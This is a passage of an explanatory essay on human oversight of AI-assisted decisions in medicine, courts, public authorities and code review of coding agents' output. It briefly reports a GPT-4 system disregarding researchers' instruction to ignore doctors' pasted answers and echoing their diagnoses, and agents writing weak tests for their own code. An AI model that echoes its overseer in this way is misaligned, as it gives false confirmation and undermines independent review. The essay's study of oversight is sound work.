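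In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. The 118 doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients the AI labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others. The labels can explain the gap of about 20 points, but not why the doctors thought the drug worked for either group. Even without AI, people often believe a useless drug works when most patients recover anyway.

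The task was artificial, and Vinas and colleagues note that doctors probably assumed someone had already validated the AI. That assumption would be reasonable in a hospital, where doctors learn to follow tested protocols. Even so, the experiments suggest that hospitals should not count on individual doctors to notice a faulty classifier from their own results. A hospital can tabulate outcomes for thousands of patients, and Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to spot a malfunction.

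### Judgement first with a more accurate AI

In the heart-sound experiment, doctors became less accurate when they changed their answers, because the AI was usually wrong by the end. When the AI is good, changing answers can make doctors more accurate. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave written cases to 70 American doctors, nearly all of them specialists in internal medicine. The team, which included Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, set up a version of GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on the differences.

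Doctors who used ordinary resources such as medical databases scored 75%, and the same doctors scored 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. A separate group that saw the AI's analysis from the start scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The AI clearly improved the doctors' work, but the differences among the last three scores were not statistically significant, so there was no sign that doctors working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

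After the judgement-first doctors saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher on this part of the task, which suggests that the judgement-first doctors kept some of their own mistakes. In both this trial and the heart-sound experiment, seeing the AI's answer drew doctors towards it, and whether that helped depended mostly on whether the answer was right.

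Everett and colleagues also found that doctors' answers can influence the AI. Judgement-first doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to disregard those answers, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of judgement-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has partly repeated what the doctor told it. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

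The trial was exploratory, and its participants had volunteered for a study of AI. They worked from complete written summaries, while a doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. If the AI's analysis misses something the patient never mentioned, a doctor who can take a history may add more than these scores suggest.

### Malpractice and the cost of disagreeing

A doctor who can judge a case independently is a useful overseer only if they are willing to disagree with the AI, and malpractice law may discourage this. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of the mock jurors sided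 with the plaintiff. In another case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% sided with the plaintiff.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives comparison figures for the brain bleed case from a study of more than 1,300 people. About 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was used, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. A radiologist who misses an abnormality therefore gets little protection from an AI that misses it too, but looks much worse if the AI detected it.

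In these experiments, the AI was right whenever it and the radiologist disagreed, so the results do not show that disagreeing with an AI is generally riskier than agreeing with it. But the dismissed AI findings that reach court will also mostly be those in which the AI was right, because when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, no patient is harmed and nobody sues.

A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow every alarm. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries that this will lead to "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. In signal detection terms, the threat of a lawsuit changes the radiologist's criterion but not their sensitivity.

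The same researchers found that jurors are more forgiving if the doctor reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed despite a correct warning from the AI. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 74.7% sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

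The radiologist's mistake and its result for the patient were the same in both versions. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to adopt a judgement-first procedure even if it catches no extra errors. This incentive may encourage them to record doctors' unaided opinions, which would be valuable evidence about oversight, but it could also reward hurried first readings done mainly to impress a jury. Bettelheim questions whether doctors will find time to read scans twice.

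Evidence on treatment decisions is more mixed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

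The Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised against it. For the non-standard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's support therefore raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. German doctors rated a non-standard dose significantly higher when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's support made no significant difference to their ratings of the standard dose. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' views may matter more there than the public's.

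The differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and every average was above the midpoint. They suggest that a doctor takes little legal risk in rejecting an AI's unusual advice in favour of standard care, but should be ready to explain a decision to reject standard advice. The penalty for missing an abnormality that an AI has flagged looks considerably larger.

For now, doctors and hospitals bear most of the consequences. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, saying that healthcare providers remain liable in most US states when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. The American Medical Association wants whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the risk to be held responsible, and in November 2026 it called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients.

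The association also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. This could matter in court as well as in the clinic. In the case where both the AI and the radiologist missed a brain bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bettelheim reports that knowing the error rates also made jurors more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

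## Courts and public authorities: reasons that stand without the score

A later scan can prove that a radiologist missed a brain bleed, but there is usually no correct answer to show whether a judge should have imposed six years in prison or four. Appeal courts therefore look at the judge's reasons. In 2016, one appeal court had to decide what those reasons must contain when the judge has also seen a computer's risk score.

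### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider the dismissed shooting charges.

The judge received a background report on Loomis with his COMPAS results attached. COMPAS is a commercial tool that compares an offender's record and interview answers with data on other offenders, and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's criminal history and record under supervision, and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years under supervision.

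Loomis argued that the use of the score denied him due process, partly because the manufacturer, Northpointe, kept secret how it weighted the answers. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also explain which factors other than the score "independently support the sentence imposed".

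This requires justification on the lenient reading, since the judge sees the score but must give reasons that hold up without it. It is weaker than the criterion in one respect, because the factors must support the sentence but need not favour it over another sentence. In Loomis's case, they did favour prison over probation, since he had gone back into custody at least five times while on parole and had picked up four new charges or arrests while on probation. But these facts give much less reason to prefer six years to four.

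A judge's other reasons may not be independent of a COMPAS score, because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. A judge who cites both a long record and a high score is partly counting the same arrests twice. Justice Shirley Abrahamson's concurring opinion cites a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. The trial judge later explained that the score had "reinforced" the other factors, but it could add little support to the criminal record because it was based mostly on that record.

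### What an appeal court can find out

When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, the trial judge said that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight, although the judge had cited the score at sentencing as a reason for ruling out probation.

The judge may well have been right, but the statement is a guess about a situation that never occurred, and people can sincerely defend a decision with reasons that did not produce it. The Supreme Court had no way to test the statement. When it reviews a sentence, it checks whether the judge explained the reasoning, relied on facts in the record and applied the correct law. A defendant who alleges that the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A transcript can show that the judge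 had other reasons, but not that those reasons would have been enough to produce the same sentence without the score.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeals court would struggle to apply this distinction, because a judge who relied on the score could list the same factors as one who only considered it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That is easier to verify, but judges may not know enough about the tool to do it. At the hearing, the Supreme Court got few answers when it asked how COMPAS works, and it had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

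A judge could give an appeal court better evidence by writing down a provisional sentence, with reasons, before seeing the score. That would be hard in a case like Loomis's, where the score was attached to the background report, but court staff could deliver the two separately.

### What judges do when they see a score

Nobody can rerun Loomis's sentencing without COMPAS, but researchers can withhold scores at random across many cases and compare the decisions. They have done this with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail.

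The first trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job, family and time in the area (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations. The decisions matched the recommendations in 69.9% of the 943 cases where judges did not see them and 75.5% of the 948 cases where they did.

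The PSA therefore moved the judges towards its recommendation in a net total of about 6% of cases, plus or minus about four percentage points. Seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. Following the PSA alone would have been worse than letting the judges decide, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

Judges in four Utah counties disagreed with the PSA far more often than judges in Dane County, usually because they were harsher. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases there. The Utah judges decided from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained everything the judges had seen. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA, judges required cash bail although the PSA recommended release. That share was 46.1% when judges had the PSA. Overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%,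 almost the same shift as in Dane County, where agreement started much higher.

Some of the Utah judges' disagreements with the PSA look like mistakes. Among people they released without seeing the PSA, 9.8% were arrested again within two years if the PSA also supported release, compared with 17.4% if it did not. The PSA evidently detected some risk that these judges had missed or decided to accept. These raw figures cannot show whether following the PSA would have led to better decisions overall, because nobody knows what the people who had to post bail would have done if released without it.

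Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's risk estimate made better predictions than people who did not, but their departures from its advice made them less accurate overall than the algorithm alone. In another experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. Virginia introduced a score in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence declined over time. In their simulation, following every recommendation would have led to fewer and shorter prison terms, but slightly more reoffending.

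Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. This is an exception to the general pattern. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* cites a review of 74 papers that found automation bias across many fields. Judges may resist scores because they have long experience of making the same decision and strong views about it, so we should not expect the same resistance from a newly hired benefits officer.

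A small average effect can also hide selective use of an algorithm's advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants each. People overrode the advice when other evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The effect may also depend on how responsive judges are to the advice when an experiment is run. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how changes in responsiveness could distort the results.

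### Why justification suits discretion better than reproduction

Suppose two judges reach different decisions in 25 files out of 100 when neither has seen a score. One of them then decides 100 files with the help of a score, and an examiner gives those files to the other judge, hiding the score and the first judge's decisions. The second judge decides 28 of them differently. Most of the failure to reproduce the decisions comes from the difference between the judges, so it is not strong evidence that the score was making the decisions.

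Real judges differ at least this much in some courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation among judges, even though courts had assigned the cases at random. Individual judges are not very consistent either. In bail cases studied by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A model trained only to imitate the judges reduced crime more than they did, probably because it applied their usual standards more consistently. A judge might therefore fail to reproduce one of their own decisions a month later, even with no AI involved.

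Justification avoids this problem because it requires only that the judge can support the decision from the file, not that every competent judge would reach the same result. Appeal courts already review discretion in a similar way. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether the trial judge had explained lawful reasons for Loomis's six-year sentence, not whether it would have imposed the same sentence itself.

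The disadvantage is that judges can cite factors that made no difference to their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail in which a simple rule using only two factors best accounted for the decisions of 75.5% of participants. American federal courts apply tests with up to 13 factors to decide whether a trademark confuses consumers, but only two of them seem to affect the outcome. A judge can thus satisfy *Loomis* by listing many independent factors, most of which played no part in the decision.

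Reasons that look sound in each case can also add up to an unfair pattern. In Virginia, judges' departures from the recommendations were related to defendants' age, marital status, employment and race, and Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. Lumbroso points out that the state did not require judges to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so the pattern emerged only in a later statistical study. Written reasons would have helped, but a judge might have been able to justify each of those sentences individually.

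Court administrators can, however, compare judges' reasons with what happened afterwards. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or certain violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a court could learn which of its judges' reasons for disagreeing are good.

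### When European law counts a decision as automated

In *Loomis*, nobody doubted that a human had passed the sentence. Under European data protection law, whether a human made the decision is often the first question, because the GDPR's main restriction covers only decisions that a machine makes alone.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank could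 not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

The *SCHUFA* ruling depends on how much the score influences the outcome, and *Loomis* on the reasons the judge gives. A loan officer might give excellent reasons for a refusal but still have drawn strongly on the score. That influence is hard to prove. Frequent agreement with the score is weak evidence of it, because the Dane County judges' decisions matched 70% of recommendations that they never saw.

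Dutch courts have had to decide when human review is only a token. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's assurance that the score had not changed the sentence. Requiring the organisation to prove that its review was real, as the Dutch appeal court did, seems fairer, since only the organisation knows what its reviewers do.

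The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without any human intervention. CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, reports the fine in *Automated decisions* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022. Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in these decisions, according to Hennis (2026) in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*.

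Hennis suggests that such reviewers need to see why the system flagged a particular driver, not just that a score crossed a threshold. A reviewer could justify a deactivation if they could open the trip records and work out whether the driver faked a journey, but not if they saw only the word "fraud", even if they had the authority to reverse it.

### The UK's duty to inquire

UK law also gives people safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, they can obtain information about the decision, make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if an AI strongly influenced the outcome. Huq proposes filling this gap with a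 much older rule.

That rule comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to follow the plan. But he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

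Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI's recommendation must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in local decision making*, applies the same duty to councils that cannot explain where their key data came from or how good that data is.

Courts do not enforce the duty strictly. In a later case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is demanding enough when an AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the standard need not change, because the more an authority depends on a system, the more it needs information about the system's reliability.

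An official can inquire thoroughly into the system and still not know whether its recommendation is right in the case at hand. The original part of the duty is closer to independent reconstructability, because it requires officials to gather enough evidence about the facts of the case to answer the legal question themselves. The Court of Appeal has added that this matters more the wider an official's discretion is. A single score is also least likely to settle the matter when discretion is wide.

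### Corroborating a face-recognition match

Police use of face recognition can go wrong when the evidence supporting a match only seems independent. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had linked a still from the security video to an old driving-licence photograph of him. Detectives put that photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person picked Williams.

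Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold such a line-up. A Maryland law passed the same year also requires additional, independently obtained evidence before a match can help establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

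The line-up added little because the software searches for people who resemble the culprit, so the innocent people it wrongly matches will resemble the culprit too. Suppose police think a matched suspect is equally likely to be guilty or an innocent lookalike. A witness picks the culprit 70% of the time and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt rises from 50% to only 58% (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5)). Now suppose police find the suspect's phone was near the shop during the theft, which would be true of 90% of culprits but only 2% of lookalikes. The probability rises to about 98%.

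The police might never have checked the phone records without the match, but the records are still strong evidence because they would probably look different if the match were wrong. What matters is whether the evidence could have shown that the AI was mistaken, even if the AI led someone to it. The same reasoning explains why Loomis's criminal record and his COMPAS score did little to corroborate each other.

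Such rules protect people only if officers follow them. In January 2025, the Washington Post reported on 23 American police departments that kept detailed records of their use of face recognition. Fifteen had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases despite internal policies that required officers to corroborate matches.

### Judgments drafted with generative AI

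A risk score is only a number, so the judge still has to find reasons for the decision. A language model can also supply the reasons, which weakens them as the main evidence appeal courts use to see how the judge exercised discretion. If a judge asks a chatbot to draft a judgment dismissing a claim, the draft may be lucid and well organised, but the chatbot would probably have written an equally lucid judgment allowing the claim. The appeal court may then be reading an argument that the judge only approved.

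Guidance from the courts concentrates on accuracy and responsibility. The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance in December 2023 and has since revised it. It holds judges personally responsible for whatever they publish in their name. It also warns that AI is a poor way to find new information a judge cannot verify, but may be a useful reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct. Using AI as a reminder is sensible because a judge who knows the field can check its suggestions by recognising the right precedent, even without having remembered it.

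The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 advises judges and their staff to verify AI output independently and cautions against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI. That summer, two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Each later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that someone on his staff had used an AI tool and that the draft had gone out before the usual review.

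Checking quotations and citations would have caught many of those errors, but it cannot show whether a judge agrees with a draft for good reasons. A judge could address this by writing down the outcome and the main reasons before asking for a draft. The judge could then see which reasons appear only in the draft and decide whether each is a welcome addition or a sign that the software changed the argument.

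The EU's AI Act classes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, so courts that use them will need competent overseers once those duties apply. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) concludes that oversight is too big a task for the judges who use a system to handle alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) likewise argues that responsibility should not rest only with judges, who may lack full control over the systems, and proposes dedicated oversight bodies.

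The evidence from Virginia supports this division of work. A judge who knows the file can say whether a recommendation makes sense for one defendant, but sees too few cases to notice if a tool, or the court's own use of it, treats one group more harshly. An oversight body with thousands of decisions could notice this if it also knew what judges decided without seeing the recommendation.

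## Code review of AI-written software

A programmer can rerun a program on any input, which a court cannot do with a sentencing hearing, so it should be easier in software to find out whether a reviewer's approval means anything. The question is also becoming urgent. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) cites an estimate that close to 30% of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 76% of new ones, used AI coding agents in early 2026.

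### What the reviewer approves

A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, edit them and run programs. When it finishes a task, it usually submits a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. A reviewer sees the lines added and removed, a written description and the results of automated tests. If the reviewer approves, the change becomes part of the program and runs on inputs that nobody considered during the review.

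In code review, the evidence, E, is the request, the existing code, and any outside facts the request depends on. The agent's code is A, and the code the reviewer accepts is D. A reviewer could reconstruct D by rewriting the change, explaining why it works, or predicting what it does on new inputs.

A reviewer can reproduce an agent's program by rewriting it. An examiner would then compare how the two versions behave rather than their text, because two programs can differ in every line and still behave identically. The test is demanding and uses up much of the time the agent saved.

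A reviewer can justify the code by explaining why it meets the request and why an obvious alternative would not. This takes less time than reconstructing the code, but reviewers can talk themselves into accepting bad code as easily as a bad loan decision.

Prediction is harder to fake. The reviewer writes down what the code will return for inputs the tests don't cover, then runs it. A wrong prediction immediately reveals a misunderstanding. But a reviewer could correctly predict that a program will charge a customer twice without realising that it shouldn't, because predicting, unlike rewriting or explaining, doesn't require knowing what the code is for.

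### Naur and the programmer's theory

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that this second kind of knowledge is the main product of programming. He called it a "theory" of how the program deals with some activity in the world, and considered the program's text and documentation secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, justify the way the program is written, and see how best to change it when new demands arise.

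Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B had its full source code and extensive documentation, and could ask group A for advice. Yet in several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Each time, group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested a simple solution within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

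Group B's proposals might well have passed every test. Naur notes that programmers can usually make a change in many correct ways, and that only someone with the theory of the program can tell which ones fit it. A reviewer who checks only whether a change works will therefore miss damage that appears years later, when the program has become too tangled to modify.

Naur argues that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. If a team approves an agent's code without building a theory of it, the program may never have been alive in Naur's sense.

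Naur goes too far in calling it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone. His evidence, a few cases from experience, shows only that it is difficult. Developers today can also question an agent about unfamiliar code. Still, a recent experiment supports the practical point. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports that Balepur and colleagues found that coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent.

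### What open-source projects require

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and maintainers, often volunteers, decide what to accept. They have traditionally assumed that whoever submits a change understands it. AI agents have made that assumption unsafe, so many projects now explicitly require submitters to understand their changes.

Hora and colleagues found 281 policies on AI contributions among the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. About 83% of the policies permit or encourage AI-assisted code, and 15% forbid it. A high level of human involvement is required by 67.3%, and 43.4% make the contributor accountable. But the "high" category covers review, understanding, testing and similar duties, so we cannot tell how many projects require understanding.

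Some prominent software projects require contributors to be able to explain the AI-written code they submit. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read and review everything an AI wrote for them and expects them to be "able to answer questions about their work during review". The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require contributors to "understand and to be able to defend everything you submit". Ghostty, a terminal program, turns away anyone who can't explain what their changes do "without the aid of AI tools".

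All three rules call for contributors to justify a change, but none requires them to be able to write it themselves. Ghostty's rule, the most precise, lets contributors learn about their code by questioning an agent, as long as they can then explain it without the agent's help. This requirement tests whether they have absorbed an explanation, but if the agent's explanation was wrong, they may have absorbed the mistake too.

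These rules also make contributors responsible for understanding their code, because maintainers have too little time to do that work for everyone. LLVM's "golden rule" is that the project should gain more from a contribution than its maintainers spend on reviewing it. The kernel's maintainers may ask for a fuller explanation to check that a contributor understands the code. But written answers are weak evidence of understanding, because the contributor can pass each question to a chatbot. LLVM discourages contributors from doing this with reviewers' feedback, but would often struggle to detect it.

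A Linux patch shows what can happen when reviewers wrongly assume that the person who submitted the code wrote it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* reports that a kernel maintainer submitted a patch written entirely by a language model without disclosing this. Other developers reviewed and tested it, but it still made the kernel slower. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, admitted that the review had been inadequate, partly because the patch wasn't labelled as AI-generated. Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules, only a human may now sign off a contribution, and that person takes full responsibility for it, but they can still sign without understanding the code.

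### How developers review agents' work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. They describe four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing finished work:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct
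- skimming the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary for signs of trouble
- trusting the agent in areas the developer doesn't know

One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) described agents as "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". A plan is therefore least reliable as a guide to the code when the task is long, which is also when reading all the code takes the most time. Developers are still tempted to trust the plan because they have often helped to write it. The study also found that developers put most of their supervision into planning to leave less to review later.

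Trusting the tests is reasonable only if they are good, and agents often write them too. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code for one project. On 15 of them, Claude made an error that it corrected before saving the work to the project's history. Eight errors were in the tests, four were in the code, and three were failures to update tests after a correct change. Practitioners whose advice appears in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) also complain that agents write poor tests, but one recommends having the model write them in the same conversation as the code because it nearly always finds problems that way. That may be a good way to catch slips, but a model that has misread the request will probably repeat the misreading in its tests.

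One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had reviewed every line and that it all "looked legit". This developer was more diligent than those who skimmed, but probably could not have rewritten the feature or explained a subtle fault in it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of code, not laziness. A participant in a study cited by *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. To keep up, someone who did nothing else for 40 hours a week would have to read at least 250 lines an hour. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

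The interviews don't show how many faults the shortcuts let through, and there are few good figures on how many defects people catch in agents' code. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed silent defects while feeling confident. Help from another AI may not solve this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but didn't find more of the serious ones or save time.

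### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a benefits office asks an agent for a function that decides whether a claimant is at least 18 on the date of the claim. The agent submits this:

```python
def is_adult(born, claim_date):
    return (claim_date - born).days >= 18 * 365
```

The function counts the days since the claimant's birth and returns "true" if there are at least 6,570. It passes three tests that the agent also wrote, rejecting a claim made on 10 February 2026 by someone born on 10 March 2008 and accepting claims made by the same person on 10 March 2026 and 10 March 2040.

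But 18 years normally include four or five leap days. This person's 18 years include four, so their eighteenth birthday comes 6,574 days after their birth. The function accepts them from 6 March, four days too early.

A reviewer who reads the code may remember leap years and see the problem. But the age is right, the names are clear and the tests pass, so a reviewer in a hurry may take "365" to mean "a year" and move on. A reviewer who predicts that the function will reject a claim on 9 March, and then runs it, will discover the mistake.

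A colleague who knows the rule but has not seen the code could write a test instead. An obvious case to test is a claim made the day before the birthday, because the right answer changes overnight. The function fails this test, which catches the mistake because the colleague started from the rule. Someone who started from the code might check that a claim succeeds exactly 6,570 days after birth, and that test would pass and make the mistake look intentional. Testing random cases would not help much either. The function would give the wrong answer for only about three in 1,000 claims from people aged 16 to 19, so a hundred random claims would miss the fault about 73% of the time.

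The colleague could also write a second version of the function that subtracts the year of birth from the year of the claim, then subtracts one if the claimant has not yet had a birthday that year. A computer can then run both versions on every combination of dates over several decades. The two versions give different results only for claims made in the four or five days before an eighteenth birthday.

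| Born | Date of claim | Is the claimant 18? | Agent's version | Colleague's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2008 | 10 February 2026 | No | No | No |
| 10 March 2008 | 9 March 2026 | No | **Yes** | No |
| 10 March 2008 | 10 March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 29 February 2008 | 28 February 2026 | Depends on the law | Yes | No |

A disagreement shows the reviewer which dates to compare with the rule, though not which version is wrong. The comparison also reveals that nobody had asked when someone born on 29 February becomes an adult in 2026, which has no such date. The colleague's version uses 1 March, but some legal systems use 28 February. If the agent's version had also used 1 March, the two would have agreed on every date, and the office might never have noticed that it had a choice to make. Knight and Leveson's programmers similarly made some of the same mistakes without talking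 to each other.

### When tools can replace the reviewer's understanding

A type checker confirms that a program uses the right kind of data in each place. It would reject a call that gives `is_adult` a name instead of a date, but it would accept the two dates in the wrong order, because both are dates. It also cannot detect the leap-day mistake.

A formal proof covers every possible input, but only for the property that someone has stated. Proving that `is_adult` accepts a claim exactly when 6,570 days have passed would be useless, because the proof would only confirm that the code follows the faulty rule. Trying to prove that the function always agrees with a correct calendar rule would reveal the fault. Ghanem makes the same point about seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof of correctness holds only relative to its specification and to assumptions about the compiler and hardware.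 Other automatic tools have narrower coverage. A fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, finds crashes but not data leaks that leave the program running normally. Code analysers can't detect that a program gives the wrong employee access to a file unless someone has specified who should have access.

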